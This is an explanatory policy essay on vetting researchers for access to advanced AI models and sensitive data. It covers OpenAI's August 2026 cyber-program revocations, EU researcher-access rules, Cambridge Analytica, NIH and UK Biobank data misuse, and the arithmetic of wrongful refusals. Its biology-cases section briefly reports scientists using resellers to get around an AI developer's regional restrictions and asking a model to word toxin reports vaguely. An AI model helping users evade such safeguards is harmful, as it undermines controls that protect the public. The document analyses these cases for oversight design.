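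A user may also learn very little from an appeal. In *Account Deactivated*, a user asks how to disprove an accusation they don't understand. OpenAI replies that a team has reviewed the account, that the outcome stands and that it can't give more information. The exchange doesn't show whether the user broke the rules.

Safety researchers are at particular risk of being banned, because testing a model's safeguards can look like abuse. Anthropic bases its warnings to API customers on violations across the customer's entire account, so one team's tests could cause trouble for colleagues who weren't involved.

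Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, so about 3% of appeals succeeded. This could mean that nearly all the bans were correct or that reviewers rarely disagree with the first decision. The figures cover all users and don't show how verification programs treat researchers. Anthropic reports that bans rose to 11.4 million in the first half of 2026.

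### The August 2026 revocations

On August 19, 2026, members of OpenAI's cyber program began reporting that they had lost access. TechCrunch covered the dispute in *Researchers complain that OpenAI revoked their access to limited cyber program*. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, members report that Daybreak Blue stopped working and that the program's page invited them to start verification as if they had never passed it. Several had received no warning. One had passed verification on August 11, and another had used the access for one day.

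OpenAI replied in the thread that a technical issue had ended access for "a limited set of users", and that it had emailed them a way to verify again. It later apologized on its help page for what it called "our error". It said it had corrected a fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts. Members had to reapply under the current requirements, with no guarantee of approval.

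Some users who lost access couldn't regain it. One reported that after three failed attempts, the page wouldn't start another. The user who posted *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) had been a member for more than a month. Support confirmed that a technical fault had caused the loss and told the user to reapply, but the new application failed. Support then said it couldn't restore the earlier approval or change the new result.

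OpenAI's explanation leaves it unclear what the fault did. If it had approved people who should have failed, OpenAI had a good reason to remove them, and some of the later refusals may have been correct. If it had only damaged the records of people who had passed properly, qualified researchers lost access because of OpenAI's mistake. The researchers couldn't find out which had happened to them. Forum posts also can't show how many people lost access or regained it, since those who regained it easily had little reason to post.

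OpenAI did poorly by the five-part standard. Members reported learning of the decision only after it took effect. The reason given was too general to answer, and they had no way to have their original approval reviewed. The interruption also affected their existing work, and one member reported being unable to open old chats in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

A researcher whom OpenAI refuses can try a competitor, as several posters with similar complaints did when they moved to Anthropic's program. But switching doesn't help someone who is studying OpenAI's models or is refused by both companies.

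### The EU's procedure for vetted researchers

Researchers who want platforms' internal data under the EU's Digital Services Act have more rights. The regulator in the country where the platform is established makes the final decision. Researchers can apply to it directly or through the regulator in their own institution's country, which makes a first assessment.

The European Commission's Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050 gives the regulator 80 working days to either send the platform a request for the data or tell the lead researcher why it can't. The regulator may take longer for reasons such as the need to check a transfer of data outside the EU or a possible risk to the EU's security.

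The platform then has 15 days to ask for an amendment. The regulator must tell the researcher about the request and decide on it within another 15 days. When a platform claims a security risk, the regulator considers how likely and severe the harm is and whether the planned protections already reduce it. Commercial concerns can justify stricter protections but aren't an automatic reason to refuse access.

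A platform that disagrees with the decision has five working days to propose mediation. The regulator may decline. If it accepts, the two sides have 20 working days from the proposal to appoint a mediator and begin mediation, which can last up to 40 more working days. The regulator can invite the researcher to take part. If mediation fails, the regulator's decision stands.

If the regulator used all of its 80 days and the platform then pursued every step, the researcher could wait about 33 weeks for the data, even without an extension, but the deadlines prevent an endless dispute.

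The regulation also gives platforms more ways to object than it gives researchers. Researchers who are refused are entitled to reasons but can't request mediation, so their main remedy is court. In Ireland, that would usually mean judicial review, in which a judge decides whether the regulator acted lawfully but doesn't normally replace the decision. Few academics can afford a lawsuit over one dataset, and a cheaper internal review would probably correct more mistakes.

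Researchers have better protection once they have access. Under Article 40(10) of the act, the regulator can end a researcher's access if an investigation finds that they no longer meet the conditions. It must first let the researcher respond to its findings and its plan to end access. A platform can report a suspected breach but can't itself end the researcher's status.

The procedure took effect on October 29, 2025, so regulators were due to decide the first applications in late February 2026. No EU-wide figures on these decisions or on actual waiting times appear to be public. Regulators must publish a summary of each request they send to a platform, but the regulation doesn't require them to publish refusals. Outsiders can therefore count successful applications without learning how many failed.

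### Would reasons help attackers?

The main argument for withholding reasons is that people can use them to evade the checks. If a developer tells a forger that the hologram on a driver's license looked wrong, the forger can fix the hologram. A detailed explanation could also reveal how the developer connects new accounts to banned ones. Explanations take staff time too, and a mistaken accusation of fraud might lead to a lawsuit.

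Explaining the denial of a US security clearance carries a similar danger, because it could show a foreign spy what investigators noticed. The government once kept much of its evidence secret for this reason. William Greene, an engineer at a defense contractor, lost his clearance and his job in the 1950s partly because of statements from informants he could not question. In 1959, the Supreme Court ruled that neither Congress nor the president had authorized this procedure.

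An employee of a defense contractor who faces losing a clearance normally gets a written statement of reasons, which might list unpaid debts or undisclosed foreign contacts. The employee has 20 days to answer and can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, with a lawyer if they can pay for one. Either side can appeal the judge's decision to an appeal board. The government publishes decisions without the applicants' names, so future applicants can see, for example, how judges treat someone who has begun repaying debts.

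The government can withhold classified information, and courts generally won't decide whether someone deserves a clearance. Cases can take months, and the employee may be unable to work during that time. Despite these limits, the clearance system shows that an organization can explain most refusals without revealing its sources.

Other fields protect different amounts of information:

- American lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit. It isn't enough to say that an applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.
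- Since a court ruling in 2014, the US government has told Americans who challenge a ban on flying whether they are on the No Fly List. It gives them an unclassified summary of the reasons when it can.
- Banks that report a customer to the authorities for suspicious transactions may not tell the customer about the report.

The rule for banks is the closest to developers' practice, but it exists to protect possible criminal investigations. A developer could reasonably withhold its reasons while it traces a network of fake accounts. The same reasoning doesn't justify refusing to tell an applicant that the developer doesn't accept their type of residence permit.

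A forger whom a developer refuses can apply again under another name, using what the first refusal revealed. The clearance system mostly avoids this problem because each applicant is a known person with a sponsor, and lying on the form is a crime. Secrecy about the rules may slow forgers down, but perhaps not for long, because someone with 20 false identities can compare the results and work out the rules, which an honest researcher with one identity cannot do.

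Silence also encourages rumors. One poster on OpenAI's forum claimed, without giving a source, that the program automatically refuses new accounts. An honest newcomer who believed this might not bother to apply.

### Reasons by category

A developer could explain most decisions without describing its detection methods. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* already lists the broad factors it considers, such as risk and intended use, so it could at least tell applicants which factor decided their case. A more useful scheme would separate simple problems from suspected abuse:

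| Problem | What the applicant learns | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Which plan or security setting doesn't qualify | Nothing |
| Document | The photo is unreadable, or the program doesn't accept this document | Tests for forgery |
| Identity | The name or face doesn't match | The matching score and threshold |
| Evidence | Which requirement the evidence doesn't meet | Confidential references |
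| Suspected misuse | The general concern, and how to ask for a review | The signals and their source |

An applicant with one of the first four problems could then correct it or point out a mistake. A developer could use the last category to avoid explaining ordinary refusals, so an auditor could check a sample of the refusals in that category.

### Human review

Some problems need a person who can make an exception. A Russian citizen born in Estonia posted that OpenAI's identity check repeatedly rejected photos of their Estonian residence permit, after they had spent €94 on a security key for the program. A reviewer with the power to change the result could have asked for a different document or arranged a video call, but OpenAI's support staff don't have that power.

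If a program refused 1,000 people a month, 200 of them asked for a review, and each review took 30 minutes, the reviews would take 100 hours a month, less than one full-time job. Reviewing ordinary bans would take much more time. If users appealed at the 2025 rate, the 11.4 million bans Anthropic issued in one half-year would lead to about 410,000 appeals. A developer could therefore give members of a small verification program a fuller review than it gives everyone it bans.

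### Provisional access

If an account appears stolen or a member seems to be attacking a hospital, the developer should suspend access immediately, then hear the member's side within a few days. If a subscription has lapsed or the rules have changed, the developer can usually give notice before revoking access.

OpenAI did this when it introduced its hardware-key requirement. In August, the deadline for existing members to comply was September 1, and OpenAI later moved it to October 1. It could have offered a similar period to members affected by its verification fault, perhaps 14 days with closer monitoring. The risk would have been greater if the fault meant that OpenAI didn't know who those members were. In that case, it could have suspended their access but put them at the front of the queue and had a person review any failure.

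Anthropic offers a form of provisional access by letting applicants use a lower tier while they wait for a higher one. The same approach would work for many revocations. A red team whose accreditation has expired could keep Defense Access while renewing it, so its members could still investigate a break-in but couldn't write new attack tools.

### Published counts

Developers could publish the number of applications, refusals, revocations, reviews and reversals for each tier, along with typical waiting times. Anthropic publishes ban totals, which shows that this is feasible. Breaking down refusals by reason would be especially useful. If half of the refusals were for unreadable documents, the developer would know to improve its photo check before hiring more security experts.

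The reversal rate can be low even if many refusals were mistaken, because applicants may give up or reviewers may defer to their colleagues. To check, a developer could give an outside auditor 200 randomly chosen refusals, including ones nobody appealed, and ask for a fresh decision on each. If the auditor would have admitted 30 of those applicants, the developer could estimate that about 15% of its refusals were mistaken.

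## The Cambridge Analytica case

Auditing refusals can't reveal the opposite mistake of leaving access with someone who misuses it. The best-known example involves Facebook data rather than an AI model. In 2014 and 2015, Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, collected data on tens of millions of Facebook users. He supplied much of it to the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica through a company he had co-founded.

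Regulators in Britain and the United States later reconstructed what happened. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, brought a case against Cambridge Analytica, which was by then bankrupt and never contested the facts. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors, made allegations against Facebook, but Facebook settled before a court could test them.

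### An approved researcher

Kogan became a lecturer at Cambridge in 2012 and founded a lab there that studied kindness and well-being. In 2013, Facebook employees began giving him data, such as the number of new friendships between each pair of countries. He had met them through his former adviser, a consultant to the company. In the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018), Kogan says Facebook emailed him the first dataset without a signed agreement. The data were totals for whole countries or age groups, so nobody could use them to identify individuals.

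In November 2013, Kogan created a Facebook app to collect personal data. People who took his surveys logged in to Facebook through the app and let it read parts of their profiles. Under the app's terms, the data was for academic use. Kogan also accepted Facebook's Platform Policy, which banned developers from selling user data, and promised Facebook that the app was for research only. According to *Written evidence submitted by Aleksandr Kogan* (2018), between 5,000 and 15,000 people used this version, and the university's ethics committees had approved the studies.

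Kogan would probably have passed a check of his identity, employer or research plan at this stage. He was who he said he was, and nothing in the regulators' findings suggests that he had yet sold any data. Facebook needed a way to notice if he later used the app for something else.

### A new purpose for an old app

Cambridge Analytica wanted to predict voters' personalities from the Facebook pages they liked, then target them with political advertising. Early in 2014, its staff approached researchers at the University of Cambridge. One of them, David Stillwell, had already collected a large Facebook dataset for academic purposes. He refused to share it with the firm, citing data protection, according to *Investigation into the use of data analytics in political campaigns* (2018), a report by the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data-protection regulator. Stillwell and Kogan worked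 at the same university, so checking their affiliation would not have shown which of them would agree to such a deal.

A change in Facebook's rules made Kogan's app more valuable. Apps had been able to collect data about their users' friends as well as their users. In April 2014, Facebook stopped this for new apps but gave existing ones another year. Cambridge Analytica had no existing app, so it needed someone who did. An organization that tightens its access rules but exempts existing members gives outsiders a reason to buy or borrow those members' access.

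Facebook had a good opportunity to look more closely on May 6, when Kogan asked to keep his extended access for research after the year was up. According to the ICO (2020), Facebook refused because the request would have breached its terms, but it left the app running. The refusal didn't lead Facebook to review what the app was already doing.

On May 29, Kogan and a colleague registered a company, Global Science Research. Six days later, it signed a contract with SCL Elections, an affiliate of Cambridge Analytica. The University of Cambridge (2018) explained that it lets its academics run businesses if they satisfy it that they do so in a personal capacity and have no conflicts of interest. Having a separate company made it easy for Kogan to show that he was acting in a personal capacity.

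The university heard about the project at the time. Kogan told Parliament that a professor at its Psychometrics Centre, where Stillwell worked, had complained to the university about how Kogan was dividing the expected money. The Psychometrics Centre's *Statement on politics* says that the university obtained formal assurances from Kogan about the centre's own data, models and software. Those assurances protected his colleagues' work, but someone also needed to check whether Facebook's users had agreed to the sale of their data.

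The new company renamed the app and replaced its terms. The new terms no longer mentioned academic use or the university, and they allowed the company to "sell" users' data. Facebook's login page linked to these terms, so Kogan hadn't hidden the change. Bird & Bird, a law firm that summarized the ICO's penalty notice, reports that Facebook did not compare the terms with its policy, check whether Kogan was keeping his promise, or audit apps periodically. Searching developers' terms for the word "sell" might have flagged this app.

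### How 300,000 people exposed up to 87 million

In the summer of 2014, a survey company recruited Americans, for a few dollars each, to take a personality test and log in through the app. Their consent was another check, and it worked at first, because half of them refused to let the app see their profiles. Kogan and Cambridge Analytica then added a promise that the app would "NOT download your name or any other identifiable information", according to Phillips in the FTC's ruling, *Opinion of the Commission*. The promise was false, because the app collected each participant's Facebook user ID, which leads directly to that person's profile.

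Unless their privacy settings prevented it, the app could also read the names, birth dates, locations and liked pages of participants' friends, without asking the friends. About 300,000 people worldwide used the app, and Facebook estimated that the app collected data about as many as 87 million people.

Kogan trained a model on the participants' test answers and likes, then used it to estimate the personalities of friends who had never taken the test. His company matched these scores to American voter records. By May 2015, it had given Cambridge Analytica data on about 30 million people. It had also given a fuller set, with all the pages people liked, to a company founded by Christopher Wylie, who had worked on the project at SCL.

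The app's rapid growth was another warning sign. By Kogan's figures, it had served at most 15,000 participants in a university lab, then gained at least 200,000 in a few months. A cap on users, or an alert when an app grew so fast, could have led Facebook to ask him why.

In 2015, Kogan asked Cambridge's ethics committee for permission to use the company's data in academic research. The committee refused, writing that Facebook's approach to consent "falls far below the ethical expectations of the university", as Research Live's *Researcher in Facebook scandal questioned in parliament* reports from letters that the *Guardian* published. The committee had identified a central problem, but it had authority only over university research, and the company had already collected the data. Kogan says the company gave his lab an anonymized copy for research, but it is unclear whether this happened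 before the refusal.

### Promises to delete the data

Facebook learned of the sale from the *Guardian*, which asked for comment before publishing an article on December 11, 2015. The SEC (2019) alleges that Facebook employees in political advertising had already called the buyer, Cambridge Analytica, "sketchy (to say the least)" and had asked in September for an investigation into whether it was scraping user data.

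After the *Guardian* contacted it, Facebook cut off Kogan's app and told him and Cambridge Analytica to delete what they had. It then accepted a series of assurances:

| Date | Assurance | What emerged later |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Kogan and Cambridge Analytica said that he had passed on personality scores; the firm then said it had deleted them | He had also passed on names, birth dates, locations and likes |
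| June 2016 | Kogan certified that he had deleted all the data his app collected | In 2019 the FTC found that other people or organizations still had the data or models based on it |
| April 2017 | Alexander Nix, Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, certified for SCL that it had destroyed all the data, including backups | Employees were still deleting copies around that time, and some models built from the data may have survived |

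Kogan's certificate of June 2016 contradicted what he and Cambridge Analytica had said in December 2015, so Facebook had reason to doubt both of them. But it waited almost another year for Cambridge Analytica's certificate. Someone independent would have had to search the firm's servers and backups to find what data remained, as the ICO did with a warrant in 2018.

Even an honest executive might have signed a false certificate. The ICO found that staff used personal email accounts, kept poor records, and weren't sure how well their deletions had worked. Deleting the original data also does little good if the recipient keeps a model trained on it. The FTC later made Kogan and Nix agree to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it.

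Facebook didn't tell the people affected. More than 30 of its employees knew about the transfer, according to the SEC, yet the company kept telling investors that misuse of user data was only a possibility. It first acknowledged the transfer publicly on March 16, 2018, the day before the *Observer* and the *New York Times* published Wylie's account.

### Penalties, and what the data was used for

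In October 2018, the ICO fined Facebook £500,000, the most the law then allowed. Facebook's revenue that year was $55.8 billion, so the fine equaled about six minutes of revenue. Facebook paid a year later without admitting liability. In the United States, it paid $100 million to settle the SEC's case and $5 billion to settle the FTC's charge that it had deceived users about their control over their data, in breach of an earlier order. The $5 billion settlement covered much more than Kogan's app.

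Kogan and Nix settled with the FTC in 2019, agreeing to destroy the data and not to mislead people about how they collect or share personal information. Britain banned Nix from serving as a company director for seven years. The ICO would have fined SCL Elections heavily, but the company was insolvent, so its creditors would have borne the cost. A contract that makes a researcher's company liable for misuse offers little protection if the company has no money when the misuse is discovered.

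The ICO's final letter, in October 2020, was less dramatic than much of the press coverage. The ICO found that the data Kogan shared with Cambridge Analytica could not have been used in Britain's referendum on leaving the EU, because it covered American voters. The ICO suspected that US campaigns had used some of the data, including in the 2016 presidential election, but couldn't determine which data any particular campaign had used. Cambridge Analytica mostly used widely available software, and its predictions were probably much less accurate for people whose data it hadn't used to train its models.

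Kogan told Parliament that his scores were right on all five personality traits for about 1% of people and wrong on all five for about 6%. He had an obvious interest in making the data sound useless. Still, the evidence that millions of people lost control of their personal information is much stronger than the evidence that this changed how anyone voted.

### The cost to other researchers

In March 2018, Latham warned in *Cambridge Analytica scandal* that legitimate researchers could become "collateral damage". On April 4, in the announcement that gave the figure of 87 million, Facebook restricted several of the interfaces that researchers used to collect data. A week later, Mark Zuckerberg told Congress that Facebook was asking whether there was "something bad going on at Cambridge University overall" (Fortune, 2018). The university replied that two Facebook employees had co-written a 2015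 study with Kogan, according to Varsity's *Zuckerberg says Facebook is ‘looking into’ legal action against Cambridge*. The case was still affecting research in 2021, when Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data from volunteers. Facebook cited its privacy obligations under the FTC order that followed the scandal. The FTC publicly objected that the order didn't prevent exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

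### How far the case applies to AI

The 2024 open letter supporting Longpre and colleagues' safe-harbor proposal urged AI companies not to repeat social media platforms' mistake of shutting out researchers who tried to hold them accountable. The letter was about social media in general rather than Kogan, and its purpose was to protect researchers' access.

Kogan's case is a much better argument for checking what people do after approval than for stricter entry requirements. Facebook's worst failures came after Kogan changed the app's purpose. He had a post at a famous university, a publication record and an existing collaboration with Facebook's own staff, and those credentials would impress many AI developers too.

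AI developers can detect and stop misuse more easily than Facebook could, as long as the model stays on their servers. For example, a political scientist might get access to study how a model describes political parties, then start sending it voter records and asking for personality profiles. The developer can see the change in its logs and block further requests. Facebook eventually cut off Kogan's app, but by then the data was on other people's computers.

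Some kinds of AI access carry the same risk as access to Facebook's data did. A researcher who downloads a model's weights or customers' conversations, or collects a model's answers for distillation, can copy them, and the developer then has only a promise that the copies will be deleted. For customers' conversations, a secure environment is safer than any certificate of deletion, because there should be no outside copy to delete.

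AI misuse can also happen much faster than Kogan's data collection did. His company needed months and hundreds of thousands of participants to build a dataset worth selling, so even a quarterly audit might have caught it. An intruder may need only one working exploit from a model. By the time an auditor reads the log, the intruder may have already used the exploit, and closing the account won't delete their copy. For the most dangerous requests, developers therefore need safeguards that work before the model answers, even for approved users.

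Slower changes of purpose are easier to manage if approval covers only one project, as it does under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act. But a rule that relies on researchers to report changes wouldn't have stopped Kogan, who had already broken his promise to Facebook.

A developer can also watch for changes it can detect without the researcher reporting them, such as a new company behind an account, rewritten terms, a sudden rise in use or a refused request for more access. Facebook could have seen all four between May and September 2014. Honest researchers also start companies and run larger studies, so the developer should first ask what has changed. If the researcher can't give a good answer, the developer can suspend access before more data leaves its servers.

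## Whether vetting prevents misuse

Facebook could have vetted Kogan thoroughly in 2013 and still lost control of its users' data. But a single scandal can't show how often vetting fails, or how much more misuse there would be without it.

### What would count as evidence

The most direct test of whether vetting prevents misuse would be to compare misuse by vetted and unvetted people who have the same access. Developers have little reason to give unvetted people that access, since vetting is meant to keep them away from the riskier model. Comparing members of a vetting program with ordinary customers is less useful, because the members' access lets them do more harm.

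A developer could compare misuse before and after it introduces a check, but a drop could have other causes. Suppose the number of members caught writing ransomware halves after a program starts asking for ID. The check may have worked, or the developer may have improved its filters in the same month. Criminals the program refused may also have moved to another company's model, which would improve the developer's figures without making anyone safer.

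Both comparisons include only detected misuse. A developer that monitors vetted users closely may find more misuse among them than among customers it barely monitors, even if the vetted users behave better.

There is little public evidence on whether vetting prevents misuse of AI models. Vetting programs are new, and the ban totals that Anthropic publishes don't separate vetted users from everyone else.

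### Five biology cases

The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, which describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for biology that could support weapons development. They used ordinary accounts or resellers to get around Anthropic's regional restrictions, and the report doesn't describe any of them as members of a verification program. The cases therefore can't show whether vetting fails, but they show the kind of applicant a vetting program would have to judge.

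The first case began when a classifier blocked a grant application. The project would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that affect how it spreads and evades the immune system. Such work can help people design vaccines or make a more dangerous virus. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but a military institute was going to do the research. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists and disguised their location.

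In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. In the third, a reseller's customer had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The other two researchers worked on venoms and toxins, mostly with stated medical aims. One of them told Claude to describe the toxins vaguely in progress reports to a national research program.

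Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists intended harm. It says that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in such technical work, and concludes that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programs for trusted users. Anthropic runs such a program, so it has an interest in this conclusion. It argues that a classifier processes only the text of a request, while a verified institution and stored records supply some context. In the chikungunya case, the military institute was one reason Anthropic investigated.

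But most ordinary checks would probably not have settled these cases either. At least some of the researchers had real posts at real institutions, and their proposals had plausible medical purposes. Scientists can also describe a project honestly without knowing its real purpose. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed their work was basic science or defense.

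Refusing everyone from a suspect institution would avoid having to judge intent, but most of the work it excluded would be harmless. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### Approved users of genetic data

Researchers have had to apply for access to much of the US government's genetic data since 2007, so the record of misuse is longer than it is for AI models. By July 2018, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had approved 42,292 requests and identified 38 policy violations, equal to about 0.1% of approved requests, according to NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations*.

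Many of the 38 violations did not involve a dishonest researcher. NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* (2018) lists mistakes by NIH itself and by the scientists who supplied the data. In one case, a software bug recorded a refusal as an approval, and the applicant downloaded the data. In at least seven others, approved users did research that their requests didn't cover. NIH suspended those users for three to six months.

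In *Human Genomic Data* (2025), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 40 confirmed violations between July 2018 and May 2024. Ten involved only missing citations. The rest included seven cases of research outside the approved request, seven security breaches and three cases in which unapproved people got access.

These numbers are low, but NIH did little to look for violations. It learned of them from researchers' progress updates, self-reports and whistleblowers, and it didn't proactively audit whether researchers encrypted the data or restricted access to their servers. A researcher who gave a dataset to a friend might never appear in the count. If NIH noticed only one violation in 20, the true rate up to 2018 would be nearly 2%.

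GAO's figures also show why a before-and-after comparison can mislead. In April 2024, NIH told its committees to reject all new requests from China, Russia and four other countries. None of the 40 confirmed violations had involved those countries, so the ban could not have reduced the number of known violations. NIH imposed it for other reasons, including doubts about some applicants' identities and the work of reviewing more than 2,500 such requests a year.

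### A professor's credentials and children's data

In one NIH case, someone with the right credentials got data for people without them. McIntire (2026) reconstructed the case from court records and interviews in the *New York Times* article *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for 'Race Science'*.

NIH gave access only to tenure-track professors and senior scientists whose institutions authorized the request. Bryan Pesta, a management professor at Cleveland State University, qualified, and in April 2018 he applied for brain and genetic data on about 9,500 children in Philadelphia, saying he wanted to study differences between men and women. He was working with a group that wanted to compare the intelligence of races, and one member had told him in an email that the stated topic would be "a sneaky way" to get the data.

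NIH approved Pesta's request for data. In August 2019, he and three others published a paper claiming that people of mixed race with more European ancestry were more intelligent, probably because of their genes. Mainstream geneticists rejected the group's work as biased and unscientific. NIH ordered Pesta to stop using the data and began an investigation. About a year later, with the investigation still open, it approved his request for data on more than 11,000 children in another project, the ABCD Study.

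In 2021, NIH suspended Pesta's access for three years, the most severe penalty it had ever imposed. By then NIH no longer controlled the data. Pesta said he had destroyed his copy but couldn't rule out that a collaborator had made another. The group has used the children's data in at least 16 papers. Pesta denies misleading NIH and defends the research.

NIH has since tightened its process. Applicants for ABCD data now need training, an approved institution and a record free of data misuse or scientific misconduct, according to ABCD Study's *What happened that led to the New York Times article of 1/24/2026?*. Pesta could have met the first two conditions in 2018. The third might not have stopped his second request, because NIH hadn't finished its investigation. A simpler rule would have been to approve no new requests from anyone under investigation.

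The same group had less success when its members applied in their own names. UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic data on 500,000 British volunteers, refused the Danish blogger Emil Kirkegaard and some of his colleagues because they were "not bona fide researchers", according to a *Guardian* report cited by McIntire. The *Guardian* also reported that the group had obtained some of the data. UK Biobank disputes this and says Kirkegaard claimed to have access while he was still trying to get it.

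### Borrowed accounts at UK Biobank

UK Biobank had a different failure in April 2026, when an anonymous researcher reported that someone was offering its data for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace. UK Biobank (2026) found three listings and traced them to data it had supplied to approved projects at Chinese hospitals. It believes nobody bought the data, which didn't include names or addresses.

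In two of the three cases, the hospitals blamed someone UK Biobank had never vetted. They said a postgraduate had used a colleague's login in one case, and a temporary employee had used a registered researcher's account in the other. UK Biobank can't verify these explanations, and a hospital has a reason to blame a junior outsider. But if the explanations are true, asking the registered researchers stricter questions would have made little difference. Giving each researcher a physical key might have helped, unless the researchers had lent those too.

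UK Biobank had also moved most of its work onto a secure online platform in 2024. Researchers were allowed to download their results but not data on individual participants. But nothing automatically checked whether a file labeled as results contained participants' data, and UK Biobank believes the sellers altered files to get them out. Its searches for leaked data missed the listings.

A few wrongful admissions or borrowed logins can cause thousands of researchers to lose access temporarily. UK Biobank responded by closing the platform to all users and notifying 28,582 researchers, some of whom worried about missing thesis deadlines. In *UKB-RAP*, chief executive Rory Collins announced a phased return from September. In November, Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported that the platform was still awaiting government approval to reopen, and that UK Biobank planned fuller checks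 on researchers and institutions.

### Dangerous pathogens and Bruce Ivins

The United States vets people who work with the most dangerous pathogens much more thoroughly than NIH vets users of genetic data. Since 2003, the FBI has had to check anyone who wants access to a listed germ or toxin, such as anthrax, for disqualifying facts, including serious criminal charges, illegal drug use and certain psychiatric commitments. Laboratories must also register, secure their stocks and report any theft, loss or release.

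Richard Henkel and colleagues (2012) reviewed 727 such reports from 2004 to 2010. They found no confirmed thefts, one confirmed loss during shipping, and eleven infections among laboratory workers. The record is encouraging, but theft may be hard to detect because a scientist can take a tiny sample and grow more, leaving the stock almost unchanged.

The worst known case predates these checks. In 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores that killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an Army microbiologist who had a security clearance and had spent years developing anthrax vaccines. Ivins died by suicide in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. A National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the spores came from.

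If the FBI was right about Ivins, the attacker had the identity, employer, skills and track record that a screener would want to see. Ivins also had a long psychiatric history. A panel of experts concluded in 2011 that this history should have disqualified him from a clearance, and that the Army had failed to follow up on information it could have obtained. Better vetting might have kept him out. But he continued to work with dangerous pathogens for several years after the FBI's new checks began.

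Since 2013, laboratories that hold the highest-risk agents have also had to assess whether staff are suitable, both before they start work and afterward. Colleagues may notice changes in a person that wouldn't appear in a database. Ongoing assessment is harder for an AI developer, whose users may work alone and never meet its staff.

### Ten bad applicants in 10,000

When few applicants intend harm, most of the people refused by even a good check are honest. Suppose 10,000 people apply to a program, 10 of them intend harm, and the check catches 80% of those 10 but wrongly refuses 5% of the rest. It would stop 8 of the 10, admit the other 2, and refuse about 500 honest people.

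Of the roughly 508 people refused, only 8, or 1.6%, intended harm. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that someone intends harm, and a developer would be wrong to give other companies the names of refused applicants as suspects. The assumed 5% rate of wrongful rejection is also optimistic for a program that relies on remote identity checks, since even the best product in the US government's test wrongly rejected about 10% of people.

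The result changes with the assumptions:

| Ill-intentioned, of 10,000 | Share caught | Share of honest people refused | Stopped | Admitted | Honest people refused | Honest people refused per person stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 5% | 8 | 2 | 500 | 62 |
| 100 | 80% | 5% | 80 | 20 | 495 | 6 |
| 1 | 80% | 5% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 500 | 625 |
| 10 | 40% | 5% | 4 | 6 | 500 | 125 |
| 10 | 80% | 1% | 8 | 2 | 100 | 12 |
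| 10 | 95% | 20% | 9.5 | 0.5 | 2,000 | 210 |

Whether a check is worth its wrongful refusals depends on how much harm it prevents. Suppose it stops 8 ill-intentioned applicants but also refuses about 500 honest researchers, or 62 for each applicant stopped. If each honest researcher loses $2,000 worth of work, the refusals cost about $1 million in total. If the program gives each member $1,000 in credits, stopping the 8 saves only $8,000, and the check isn't worthwhile. If the program instead offers a model that can break into company networks, and each of the 8 would have a one-in-ten chance of causing $10 million in damage, stopping them saves $8 million on average.

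That saving shrinks if people who are refused access can get what they want elsewhere. If half of them find an equally capable model, the check saves $4 million, which is still more than it costs. If nine in ten do, it saves $800,000, which is less than it costs. Developers therefore have the strongest case for strict vetting when an ability isn't available from any open-weight model or careless competitor.

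The strictest check in the table stops 1.5 more ill-intentioned people than the original one and refuses 1,500 more honest researchers. Under the same assumptions, it saves another $1.5 million but costs another $3 million. It is worthwhile only if the average ill-intentioned member would cause more than $2 million in damage. An average that high is easy to believe for a model that could help someone start an epidemic, where even a very small chance of success means enormous expected harm, but harder to believe for a model that helps analyze malware.

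A developer can also reduce wrongful refusals without weakening the check. If a human review restored access to 400 of the 500 honest people refused, the check would wrongly refuse only about 12 people for each person it rightly stopped. The review would still have to keep out the 8 people the check rightly stopped.

### Compared with other controls

UK Biobank organizes its protections around the Five Safes, a framework from Britain's Office for National Statistics that covers data, projects, people, settings and outputs. The British government's new guidance on genetic data is also based on this framework, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026). Vetting deals mainly with people and projects. The protections for data, settings and outputs matter most when a person has been misjudged.

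Monitoring can catch someone whose intentions change after approval, or who borrows an approved account. Anthropic discovered the chikungunya platform because of a blocked request. But monitoring works less well when the developer can't see what users do. The platform sent some traffic through a service that kept no records, which is one argument for requiring vetted users to let a developer retain their data. Monitoring also can't determine a user's intent in work like the venom research, which Anthropic's biology classifier mostly let through by design.

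A secure environment protects data only if someone controls what leaves it. All of Us, an NIH program that collects health and genetic data from Americans, requires researchers to work on its cloud platform. The platform alerts staff when someone moves a large amount of data, and staff also do random audits. Even so, the US health department's inspector general found that NIH hadn't ensured that users' access stayed within the program's rules (HHS OIG's *The National Institutes of Health Needs to Improve the Cybersecurity*). By April 2026, NIH had put in place a control on downloads of detailed participant data (HHS OIG's *NIH Cybersecurity Oversight*).

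UK Biobank estimates that checking every output by hand before release would take more than 80 full-time staff, and it does not expect to have an automated system until early 2027.

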